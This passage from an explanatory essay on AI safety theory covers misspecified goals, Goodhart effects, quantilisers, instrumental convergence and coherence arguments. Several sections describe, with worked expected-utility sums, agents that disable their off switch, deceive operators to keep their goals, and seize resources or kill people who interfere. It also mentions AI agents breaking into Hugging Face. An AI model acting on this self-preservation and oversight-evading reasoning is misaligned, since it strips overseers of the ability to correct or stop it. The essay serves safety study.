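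The story also shows why testing might not help. A weak AI with Hibbard's goal can make people smile only by pleasing them, so it seems to work as intended. Once the AI is able to make molecular faces, the same goal leads it to make them.

Paul, a commenter on the Arbital page, agrees that penalising bad solutions one at a time looks "totally doomed". But he takes this as a reason not to build an AI that pursues an explicitly defined goal, and expects reasonable developers to avoid such designs. Yudkowsky suspects that the alternatives Paul favours would also end up maximising something once somebody worked out the details. If Paul is right, edge instantiation is a good argument against building AIs that pursue explicitly defined goals, but a weaker reason to expect disaster from AI in general.

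### Scarcity and the shape of the goal

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) warned that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". For example, a car whose only goal is to arrive as early as possible will burn a lot of fuel, because saving fuel would slow it down. The temperature of the back seat is also missing from its goal, but changing it wouldn't help the car arrive earlier. A variable goes to an extreme when that helps with the objective, often because the variable and the objective compete for a scarce resource.

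Suppose there are 100 units of land to divide between grain, which the goal measures, and woodland, which people also value. Let x be the land used for grain and y the woodland. The best split depends on the goal:

| Goal | Grain (x) | Woodland (y) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 100 | 0 |
| x + 0.1y | 100 | 0 |
| √x + 0.1√y | 99 | 1 |
| log x + 0.1 log y | 91 | 9 |

Under the first goal, each unit of land converted from woodland to grain adds 1 point. The second goal gives woodland some weight, but converting a unit still adds 1 point for grain and subtracts only 0.1 for woodland, however little woodland is left. Maximising the second goal therefore leaves no woodland, even though woodland is part of the goal.

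The square roots give each kind of land diminishing returns, so the first unit adds more to the score than the fiftieth. At the best split, a little more grain adds as much to the score as a little more woodland. This means 1/(2√x) = 0.1/(2√y), so √y = 0.1√x and y = x/100. Woodland gets about 1 unit out of 100. Returns diminish faster with logarithms, and the condition becomes 1/x = 0.1/y, so y = x/10 and woodland gets about 9 units.

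The last three rows all give woodland a weight of 0.1 and differ only in the shape of the goal. The amount of land matters too. With 10,000 units instead of 100, the square-root goal would leave about 99 units of woodland. That is still 1% of the land, but it might be as much as people need.

The effect does not always arise. If the wood shelters the crops, an agent that wants only grain will keep as much woodland as helps the harvest. If the score stops rising at 60 units of grain, the agent has no use for the other 40, except perhaps as insurance against a bad year.

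### When an incomplete goal does serious harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, people value L attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each one. A robot's goal covers fewer than L of these attributes and rises with each one it covers. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Every attribute has a lowest possible level. The robot keeps improving its score for as long as it can, and its goal never changes.

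Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the goal is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could reduce a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase one the goal includes, and get a higher score.

The lowest level might still be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. The main condition is that, for every level of utility, the possible states of the world that are at least that good form a bounded region (a compact set, in mathematical terms), so that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Maximising any incomplete goal then eventually pushes people's utility below any given level, however low, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. If the region is unbounded for some level, a robot could pursue at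 least one incomplete goal to the limit without this happening.

In the land example, suppose people's utility is √x + √y, where x is grain and y is woodland, and they start with 20 units of grain and 80 of woodland, for a utility of about 13.4. A robot that maximises grain helps at first, raising utility to 14.1 at an even split, but utility falls back to 13.4 when grain reaches 80 units and to 10 when the woodland is gone. The harm stops there because woodland can't fall below zero. The unlimited harm in the theorem requires something that can keep getting worse. The harm in this example also depends on diminishing returns in what people value. If their utility were x + y instead, every split would be equally good and the robot would do no harm.

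Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers give the system a goal that covers only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimises these two, overall utility rises, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same eventually happens with any other pair of attributes.

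The theorem applies whatever method the robot uses to improve its score. But it describes what happens in the limit, and a real system might stop, or people might replace its goal, while it is still doing good.

### Goals learned from people's judgements

Developers often train a goal instead of writing one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a language model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers the raters prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A goal learned this way may reflect everything the raters care about, but it contains errors.

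*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward for an answer as its true value plus an error, and examines when these errors ruin the result. (Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.) Developers commonly penalise a model for moving too far from the original language model, and measure the distance by KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. They hope that staying close to the original will keep the model from exploiting the errors much.

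This fails if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose one answer in a thousand mistakenly receives a bonus of a million points. The average reward rises by 1,000, though the other 999 answers are no better. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and being no more useful.

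More reassuringly, they prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit. For example, if true value and error follow the same bell curve, an answer that scores ten points above average has an expected true value five points above average.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (fragments of text) and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one of the random samples was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, while adding a large KL divergence. This is modest evidence that those reward models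 were safe from the worst case, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

Earlier experiments had nonetheless found that too much optimisation makes language models worse. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the reward model's errors are not independent of the answers' quality. For instance, if the reward model makes large errors only about mediocre answers, most answers with extremely high scores will be mediocre. Capping the reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure, but it can distort the goal. For example, a share-trading system with a capped reward would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

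A goal can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can be in an ordinary state worth 0, at an instrumental goal worth −1, or at a final goal worth a large number M. After reaching the final goal, the agent must spend a very long time in the ordinary state. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a reward of M/20 because it helps the agent reach the final goal. Staying at the instrumental goal forever then earns M/20 on average, which is more than the agent would get from rare visits to the final goal. The agent therefore stays there, and its true average is −1, the worst possible, even though the designer gave the final goal the highest reward.

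### Covering everything people value

One way to avoid this is to give an AI a goal that includes everything people care about. The highest-scoring outcome would then be the best one, because nothing people value would be left out and sacrificed. But getting the goal almost right may not be enough. Danaher quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with dialling his phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right does not reach a person who is 90% similar to him.

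In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much information a safe goal would need, for goals that score outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. They first compare two robots that know nothing about what people want. One is controlled by a random, untrained neural network, so it falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and maximises a randomly chosen goal, so it rearranges the world into something people would probably find catastrophic. The second robot is more dangerous because it is competent. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of the two robots' outcomes.

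One proof shows that a highly capable agent can stay above the threshold only if its goal contains at least D/p bits of information about people's preferences. D is larger when a random goal does worse relative to the threshold. Each outcome has some chance of being one that a capable agent could bring about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in, and p is the highest of these chances. The bound divides by p because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unreachable, so the goal has to identify many alternatives.

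The theorem's bound depends on the information needed to find a safe outcome, which may be much less than the information needed to describe one fully. For a software agent that runs an electricity grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the goal might need millions or billions of outcomes. But suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a random goal achieves about 0.001 (strictly, its average plus half its standard deviation). D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the goal needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which would fit on a memory stick. The bound is prohibitive only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare or hard to reach, and nobody has measured either.

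The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value, and argue that the bound could remain large. Human preferences have much more structure than that, so a goal might need far less information than these examples suggest.

The phone number comparison is also too pessimistic as a general rule. Getting a weight wrong can be much less harmful than leaving something out, at least when the goal has diminishing returns. In the land example, woodland has a tenth of the weight of grain in the logarithmic goal, and 9 units of woodland still remain.

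### Optimising less

Another approach is to accept a flawed goal and optimise for it less strongly. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any limit on how much information a goal may contain, some goal pursued with a limited degree of optimisation does better than a robot that lies harmlessly on the floor. Developers already limit optimisation when they stop training early or penalise a model for differing from its original version. The theorem only shows that a suitable combination of goal and degree of optimisation exists, so developers would still have to find it.

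Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more precise method called quantilisation, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take and how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent, keeping their relative probabilities. A 1% quantiliser scales the top 1% of the probability up to 100%, so no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most 100 times that of the base distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

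Suppose a human is equally likely to choose any of 10,000 plans, one of which causes $1 million of damage while the others cause none. The human's expected damage is $100. If the damaging plan happens to score highest, a maximiser is certain to choose it. A 1% quantiliser picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans, so it has a 1% chance of choosing the damaging one, and its expected damage is $10,000. According to MIRI, quantilisation is the best strategy among those that limit expected damage in this way.

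The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If a human would cause the disaster one time in 100, a 1% quantiliser might cause it every time. Taylor also found that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. If each choice carried a 1% risk of disaster, 100 independent choices would give a 63% chance of at least one. Limiting risk this way also makes quantilisers less useful. If a human would think of a brilliant plan one time in a million, a 1% quantiliser would choose it at most one time in 10,000.

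Quantilisers have an advantage over simple satisficers. A satisficer may build a maximiser because that plan is good enough, but a quantiliser will rarely choose it if the base distribution makes it very unlikely. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that a natural way to build a quantiliser is to sample from a generative model, a program that has learned to produce examples like those in its training data. The base distribution would then inherit whatever was dangerous in those examples. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilisers along with other decision rules, using a base distribution that treats every outcome as equally likely instead of imitating people.

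Low-impact penalties limit what an AI changes, whatever its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a robot leaves every attribute outside its goal unchanged, and its goal values the remaining attributes correctly, every gain in its score is a real gain for people. In practice nobody can list all the attributes, so Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed penalising any large difference between the world as it is and the world as it would have been without the AI. This penalty would also discourage large changes that people want, such as a cure for cancer. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that nobody knew a formula that captured the intuitive idea of low impact. He added that some perverse solutions have little impact, so a penalty would not prevent them.

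Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting people change the robot's goal at regular intervals. If the robot can destroy things for tiny gains in its score, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. But if it wastes nothing, people can give it a goal that covers the attributes where extra resources would currently do the most good, and change the goal as those attributes improve. In the land example, people would tell it to increase grain until the split was even and then stop. If the robot also keeps everything outside its current goal constant, people can eventually reach the best possible state by repeatedly having it trade some of the attribute that matters least at that point for more of the one that matters most.

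This would solve edge instantiation well, because no single goal has to be complete. It works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react, people know what they value at each step, and they can still change the robot's goal. A maximiser has a reason to prevent such a change if it would lower its score.

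## Why most goals call for survival, resources and the removal of obstacles

A maximiser that has reason to stop people changing its goal has much the same reason to stop them switching it off. Suppose an agent has a single task, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It has a 90% chance of success if it keeps running and no chance if people switch it off, and it thinks there is a 20% chance that they will. It can leave its off switch alone, or it can disable it first, which takes time and lowers its chance of success from 90% to 89%.

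- Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72.
- Disabling it has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89.

An expected utility maximiser therefore disables the switch. It does so whether it is making paperclips, calculating digits of pi or looking for a cure for a disease, because the calculation doesn't depend on the task.

If the chance of shutdown is s, the agent gains by disabling the switch only when 0.9s is greater than 0.01, which means s must be above about 1.1%. An agent that is almost sure people will leave it running has no reason to disable it. Its designers could also add a penalty for disabling the switch, but the penalty would have to exceed 0.17, the gap between the two options. If the chance of shutdown rose to 50%, the gap would grow to 0.44 and a penalty of 0.2 would no longer be enough.

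The agent doesn't have to value its own existence. Suppose that after a shutdown, people would give the task to another machine with an 85% chance of success. Leaving the switch alone would then be worth 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.89, the same as disabling it. With a better replacement, the agent would prefer to leave the switch alone.

In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American, Russell makes the argument with a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot can't do that if it is switched off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. Russell proposes giving the robot the goal of satisfying human values while leaving it unsure what they are, so that a person reaching for the switch gives it useful information about those values.

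For example, the robot might assign its plan an 80% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If people switch it off only when the plan is bad, keeping the switch is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, while disabling it is worth 8 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. The robot therefore keeps the switch, and would still keep it if people mistakenly stopped good plans less than half the time. But if the probability of a good plan rose to 99%, the robot would keep the switch only if people stopped good plans less than about 2% of the time. The remedy therefore gets weaker as the robot becomes more confident, unless people also make fewer mistakes.

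### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

Survival is one of several instrumental goals that writers on AI safety expect most agents to share. Omohundro described a set of drives in 2008. Bostrom gave a similar list of five goals in 2012 and kept it in his 2014 book.

| Omohundro's drives | Bostrom's instrumental goals |
|---|---|
| Protecting itself from harm | Survival |
| Protecting its utility function, and its way of measuring utility | Keeping its final goals |
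| Understanding and improving itself | Better reasoning and knowledge |
| Using resources efficiently | Better technology |
| Acquiring resources | Acquiring resources |

Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people have no urge to fill in a tax return, but they do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want. He calls instrumental goals convergent when "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many final goals and circumstances. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth what an agent must give up to get it.

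An agent has reason to keep its final goals because it judges any change by the goals it has now. Suppose a chess robot wins 1,000 games a year, and its owner wants to change its goal so that it plays draughts as well. It would then win perhaps 500 games of chess and 500 of draughts. Draughts wins count for nothing under its present goal, so the change would halve its achievements by that measure. Bostrom thinks keeping final goals is more basic than survival for software, which can copy itself or move to another machine. An agent might accept losing one copy if others with the same goal carried on.

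An agent usually has reason to keep its goals unchanged, but there are exceptions. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, because they would not make deals with it otherwise. It might delete a part of its goal that takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision. Omohundro adds that an agent facing destruction might accept a change that preserves some of its original goal.

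An agent also has to protect its way of measuring success if its goal concerns the world and not the measurement. Omohundro imagines a chess robot with an internal counter of games won. If its goal is to make the counter as high as possible, it can stop playing chess and increase the number directly. But a false count doesn't help it win games, so a robot with that goal has to keep the counter accurate.

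Better reasoning helps an agent choose better plans, and more knowledge helps it predict their results. But both take time and computing power, so improving them is not always worthwhile. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Similarly, an agent with access to reliable expert advice may not need much knowledge of its own. The incentive to improve reasoning and knowledge is strongest when an agent has an open-ended goal and a chance to become the first superintelligence, since it could then shape the future to suit that goal.

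Better technology lets an agent make more of what it wants from the same materials, and an improvement made once keeps increasing output. A change that takes a day to make and speeds up the work by 1% makes up for the lost day in about 100 days, so an agent with only a week left would skip it.

Resources help an agent pursue its final goal and all the other goals on the list. In an example from Bales and colleagues, an AI whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems could use money to hire research assistants or to pay for computers that search for proofs. Bostrom argues that even an agent whose goals concern only its home planet could use the rest of the universe. It could build computers elsewhere to work out how best to run the planet, and defences to protect it. With advanced enough technology, this might take little more than launching one probe that builds copies of itself.

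Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* explains the idea with a story about explorers who find a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. They can't tell what it is for, but they can guess that intelligent beings built it, because moving matter and energy efficiently helps with many purposes. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* suggests a shortcut for spotting strategies that serve many goals: if a paperclip maximiser would want something that has nothing specifically to do with paperclips, agents with many other goals probably would too.

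A convergent strategy has to be better than the alternatives for most goals, not just better than doing nothing. In Arbital's example, a $20,000 plane ticket would get someone to San Francisco, but buying it isn't the best strategy if another seller offers a ticket for $400. Arbital proposes taking all short computer programs that could serve as utility functions, and calling a strategy convergent if it seems best for at least 90% of them. This makes "most goals" more precise, but someone still has to judge which strategies would be best. The case for convergence is strong for a broad strategy such as acquiring resources, and weaker for a narrow one such as mining with pickaxes.

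### Why people's interests drop out

None of these instrumental goals is directed against people. The danger comes from combining them with a final goal that gives people no weight.

Suppose an agent's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it has two plans. The first makes a million paperclips on empty land and harms nobody. The second takes over a town's land and water supply and makes a million and one. The agent prefers the second plan because it makes one more paperclip. More formally, let x be the number of paperclips in an outcome and h be how well people fare. If utility depends only on x, changing h in any outcome doesn't change any plan's expected utility, so the agent would rank the plans the same way whether the harm was a mild inconvenience or the death of everyone.

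This is the point of Yudkowsky's line about atoms. An indifferent agent wouldn't give up a single paperclip to hurt people or to spare them, whereas a hostile one would give up some to hurt them. Yudkowsky calls leaving people alive an opportunity cost, which is the value of whatever the agent could have made from them instead, in a list of claims that the economist Caplan (2016) answered point by point. The conclusion applies only to indifferent agents. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) adds that an AI that loved people would not want to take them apart for their atoms.

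Giving people some weight may not be enough, for the same reason that a small penalty doesn't protect the off switch. If the goal is x + wh, the agent spares the town only if w times the harm exceeds the value of the extra paperclips. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves a version of this for an agent that can take resources from one region and use them in another. It also notes that the places where people live are rich in energy. Each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds about 100 million joules.

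Bostrom gives a second reason for expecting harm when he writes in a footnote that people "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". In the off-switch example, if people still have a 5% chance of stopping the agent after it disables the switch, its expected utility falls from 0.89 to about 0.85. The agent would therefore gain by removing this threat if the effort lowered its expected utility by less than about 0.04. Omohundro makes the same argument about a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug the chess robot. The robot has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid murder.

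An agent could have either reason without the other. It might see people as a threat even if it had more energy than it could ever use, or want their land even if nobody could stop it. But it could remove a threat without violence. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe an agent that deceives its operators so that they won't change its goal. An agent that could make itself hard to switch off might have no further reason to harm anyone.

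An agent that is indifferent to people can also behave well for as long as doing so serves its goal. An agent that wants digits of pi might work hard for people who supply it with computers. Bostrom warns that it would turn against them as soon as it expected to calculate more digits by destroying them. Years of helpful conduct would then be poor evidence of what it would do with more power, since a benevolent agent could have behaved identically.

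### What the derivation assumes

Getting from the off-switch calculation to an agent that takes everything it can requires four further assumptions:

- More resources always serve the goal. According to Arbital, an agent will use every joule of energy it can get if, for any plan, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. This is clearly true of making paperclips. It can also be true of keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible, because the agent can always build a stronger fortress around the button. It is false of an agent whose goal is to do nothing, or of one with a limited task and a penalty for having a large impact. As with Bostrom's million paperclips, a fixed target can still leave an agent wanting resources to check its count, if they cost it nothing it values.
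- The agent has a long horizon. A robot that has to deliver one cup of coffee by ten o'clock may want to protect its off switch until then, but it has no time to benefit from a power station.
- Resources are cheap to acquire. Bostrom accepts that agents without advanced technology may find that expansion costs more than it brings in. The same may be true of agents with equally powerful rivals, which may already have claimed whatever was available. If people are strong enough to resist, the cheapest way to get resources from them may be trade.
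- The agent has real options to act. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program has no options outside its search space. It considers moves on the board, and unplugging is not a move.

The objection about chess programs is right about ordinary ones, and it shows that a goal alone doesn't make a system dangerous. The system must also be able to represent its own shutdown as an event in the world and do something about it. The objection is weaker against an agent that can run commands on a computer, because such an agent has many options that nobody listed in advance.

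The value of trying an option depends on the agent's chance of succeeding. Suppose the agent in the off-switch example knows that people will certainly switch it off if they catch it tampering. If its chance of getting away with it is r, trying to disable the switch is worth 0.89r, which exceeds the 0.72 from leaving the switch alone only if r is above about 81%. A weak agent may therefore leave the switch alone, while a stronger one with the same goal disables it.

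### How much of this needs a maximiser

The basic reason to avoid shutdown doesn't depend on the theorems behind steps 1 to 3. If the only possible outcomes are success and failure, an agent just has to prefer success and choose the option that makes it more likely. It doesn't need a utility function covering everything else, and its other preferences can be incoherent, like those of Yudkowsky's diner about pizza. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understands why a robot that wants to play chess should try not to be turned off. People reason the same way when they buy a plane ticket to get somewhere. This reasoning can also lead an agent to want money, information or better tools.

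The agent's indifference to people doesn't depend on maximisation either, because it arises from a goal that gives no weight to their welfare. But an agent that isn't a maximiser may have habits or rules that keep it from harming them.

The more extreme conclusions need something close to full maximisation. If the chance of shutdown were 2%, leaving the switch alone would be worth 0.882 and disabling it 0.89. A maximiser would disable the switch for a gain of 0.008, while an agent that settled for a reasonable chance of success might leave it alone. An agent also has to be very thorough to destroy a town for one more paperclip, or to keep gathering energy down to the last joule. The penalty of 0.17 also assumes that the agent can compare task success with obedience on a single scale, and there may be no such figure if its preferences are incomplete.

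Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model describes an agent that always finds the best plan, which no real system can do. They argue that a powerful system that only approximates this would probably strip a region of its resources too, if it could work out how. But their model can't show how capable a real system would have to be before it started to do so. If the critics of steps 1 to 3 are right, people would still have to worry about an agent that can plan, wants to finish its task and sees them as in the way. But they would have less reason to expect it to pursue every small advantage, however much that harmed them.

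## Whether coherence says anything about behaviour

The argument that capable agents will maximise expected utility is useful only if maximisers behave differently from other systems. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that they need not. He accepted that a very capable system will probably look coherent to people. But any behaviour maximises some utility function, so he concluded that people can't predict anything about what a system will do just from knowing that it is a maximiser.

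His proof uses histories and policies. A history is a complete record of what an agent has observed and done so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action after every possible history. For any policy π, define the utility of taking action a after history h as

U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after h, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π gets 1 at every step, the most it could get, so it maximises expected utility whatever π is.

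One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches, because its motors are wired to a random number generator. The utility function that fits its behaviour assigns 1 to each twitch at the moment the robot makes it, and 0 to anything else it might have done. The robot maximises this function perfectly, but it harms no one and has no use for more electricity. One objection was that it might seize resources so that it could go on twitching. Shah replied that an agent trying to twitch as much as possible would be dangerous, but this robot isn't trying to do anything. If it breaks down, the function that fits its behaviour must assign 1 to breaking down at that moment.

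A researcher who had earlier helped to publish the same construction pointed out that the definition needs a correction if an agent's history can end. Suppose an agent could run for ten steps, but π has it shut itself down at the third. Following π earns 3. If the agent refuses to shut down, it earns nothing for the third step but can earn 1 at each of the remaining seven by following π from its new situation, for a total of 9. So π is no longer the best policy, and an agent that was supposed to be harmless has a reason to avoid shutdown. Setting utility to 0 at every step from the first departure from π onward fixes this, because refusing then earns only 2. Shah had assumed an agent that runs forever, for which either definition works.

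Shah sees von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. With ten outcomes, someone could record an agent's choice from each of the 45 pairs, but if its preferences are transitive, they could just rank the ten outcomes. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, yet if the agent obeys the axioms, ten numbers, one for each outcome, are enough to work out every choice. The axioms don't restrict what those numbers are.

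Shah also suggests imagining an AI that can predict everything with certainty. Most of the axioms concern lotteries, so they would require little more of this AI than a consistent ranking of outcomes. A paperclip maximiser with perfect foresight would be no safer than one that had to guess. But nobody would infer a catastrophe from a consistent ranking alone, so the danger must come from what the agent ranks highly.

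The same is true of the claim that a slightly wrong goal leads to disaster. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and its designer mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe. That mistake could lead to nothing worse than a stubbed toe. Small errors are much more dangerous in a goal like making people smile, which an agent can pursue without limit.

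Shah agreed that nobody would deliberately build a superintelligent twitching robot, and he thought people probably would build agents with goals. He also expected a system with an explicit utility function to behave as if it had a goal, because a function simple enough to write down usually describes a goal. He argued that these are claims about people and engineering and that no coherence theorem proves them, but he did not argue that AI is safe.

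### What the preferences are about

Circular trades are a mistake only for an agent with certain preferences. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who developed Shah's objection, describes a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to continue to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. She has wasted $150 if she cares only about which city she is in, but if she cares about the whole journey, she may have wanted a round trip.

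Defenders could require an agent's preferences to be about states, meaning snapshots of the world at one moment. Ngo thinks this excludes too many ordinary goals. For example, an author might want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, and nobody could tell from a single snapshot whether she had succeeded. Shah's example is a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

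The restriction doesn't make coherence easy to test either. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without contradicting itself. Real agents also never return to exactly the same state, because they are older and have new memories. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later can say that the choices were different, since the second time they remembered refusing. And if nobody knows the agent's beliefs, any short series of actions can be justified by some strange set of beliefs. Ngo concludes that people should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and should talk about goal-directedness instead, while admitting that the term is vague.

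One way to repair the coherence argument is to treat two histories as the same outcome if no process that shapes agents would select for one over the other. Two random sequences of twitches would then count as one outcome, so no utility function could prefer one to the other, and Shah's construction would fail. Ngo answers that this relies on facts about which goals agents are likely to have, and that coherence adds little given those facts. The repair is sensible, and people do something like it when they call a friend inconsistent, but it supports Shah's claim that the theorems need additional assumptions.

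The AI researcher John Wentworth argues that the theorems constrain behaviour when utility depends on outcomes or resources. For example, an agent that cares only about how much fruit it ends up with can't justify a loss like Alice's three apples by saying it enjoyed the trades. Shah accepts this, but asks why anyone should assume that an AI's preferences take that form. If the reason is that people will want useful agents, he already agrees that such agents will have goals, but says that this argument doesn't need the theorems.

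Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the mathematics of AI safety, reads Yudkowsky as claiming that if an agent has goals, expected utility is the right way to model how it pursues them. She thinks he never meant to derive goals from coherence. She also expects powerful agents to have goals, because defending the world against dangerous AI would take elaborate long-term plans, and producing such plans is almost by definition goal-directed.

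Shah's counterexample is Google Maps, which finds good routes and doesn't try to acquire resources. Kosoy replies that Google Maps works within a map that people gave it. A general intelligence has to build its own model of the world, and any good model will show that resources are useful. Such a model would give the system the knowledge it needs to seek power, but having that knowledge doesn't establish that the system would act on it.

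In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez offers a way to exclude the twitching robot. He agrees that every object in the universe maximises some utility function, but argues that if it is a good idea for an observer to model something as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to that observer. The observer would have to know every twitch already to write down the robot's utility function, so the function would not help them predict the next one. But someone who knows only that a chess program is trying to win can predict that it will probably beat them, without knowing how. This is a better definition of a maximiser, though it leaves open which systems will meet it.

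A similar argument concerns the size of a policy. A policy with no pattern would have to list an action for every history. With ten possible observations at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences after 100 steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real system must therefore follow a shorter rule, but the rule doesn't have to be a goal. The robot needs only a random number generator, and another of Shah's harmless agents always picks the option labelled A.

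### Coherence as a pressure

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace accepts that coherence does not rule out any behaviour. She argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely, because an agent may be in conflict with itself even if an outsider can find a utility function that fits everything it does.

She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument. Similarly, a twitching creature might have real preferences that conflict. If it can notice the conflict and fix it, its behaviour will change, even if some other utility function fitted the twitching well.

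In another of her examples, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. The assistant has made no mistake if it just likes agreeing to things, but if it wants the user to have a good membership and to save money, it has wasted money and has a reason to change.

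Grace expects agents to become more goal-directed as they resolve inconsistencies in their preferences. Suppose an agent sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen. It will probably settle on a value of about twelve, and is unlikely to adopt an unrelated goal. It will then waste less and pursue balls more effectively, just as a company gets more done if it stops rotating through three chief executives with different plans.

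This pressure has limits. An agent that consistently values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is already coherent, so it has no internal reason to change. Its owner might have a reason to change it, if the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent later buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The pressure can also be weak, since people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. Grace doesn't claim that this pressure will make advanced AI goal-directed.

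It is also hard to say what counts as a preference inside a machine. Grace suggests, tentatively, that it is whatever tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. An agent with such preferences already has something like goals, so her argument gives good reason to expect weak goals to become stronger, but it doesn't apply to a system without goals.

### The premise about outcomes

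Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in 2026, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He argued that Shah's objection misses how the argument works in practice. If training rewards an agent for what it ends up with, paying to trade in a circle lowers its reward, so training removes the habit. An agent could in theory have an overwhelming desire for histories that contain circular trades, but the same training would remove that desire. He added that agents with such arbitrary preferences would have been too incoherent to carry out the break-in.

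Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that this argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek resources and resist interference. Coherence supports only the second part, because a competent agent could have desires that aren't about outcomes, such as a desire to act at random and never plan ahead.

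Byrnes agrees that training can supply the missing premise. Developers already use reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether an answer is correct and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. He strongly expects powerful AIs to care almost entirely about outcomes, but he classes this as a prediction about what developers will do. No theorem rules out other kinds of AI, and he thinks this leaves an important opening for people trying to make AI safe.

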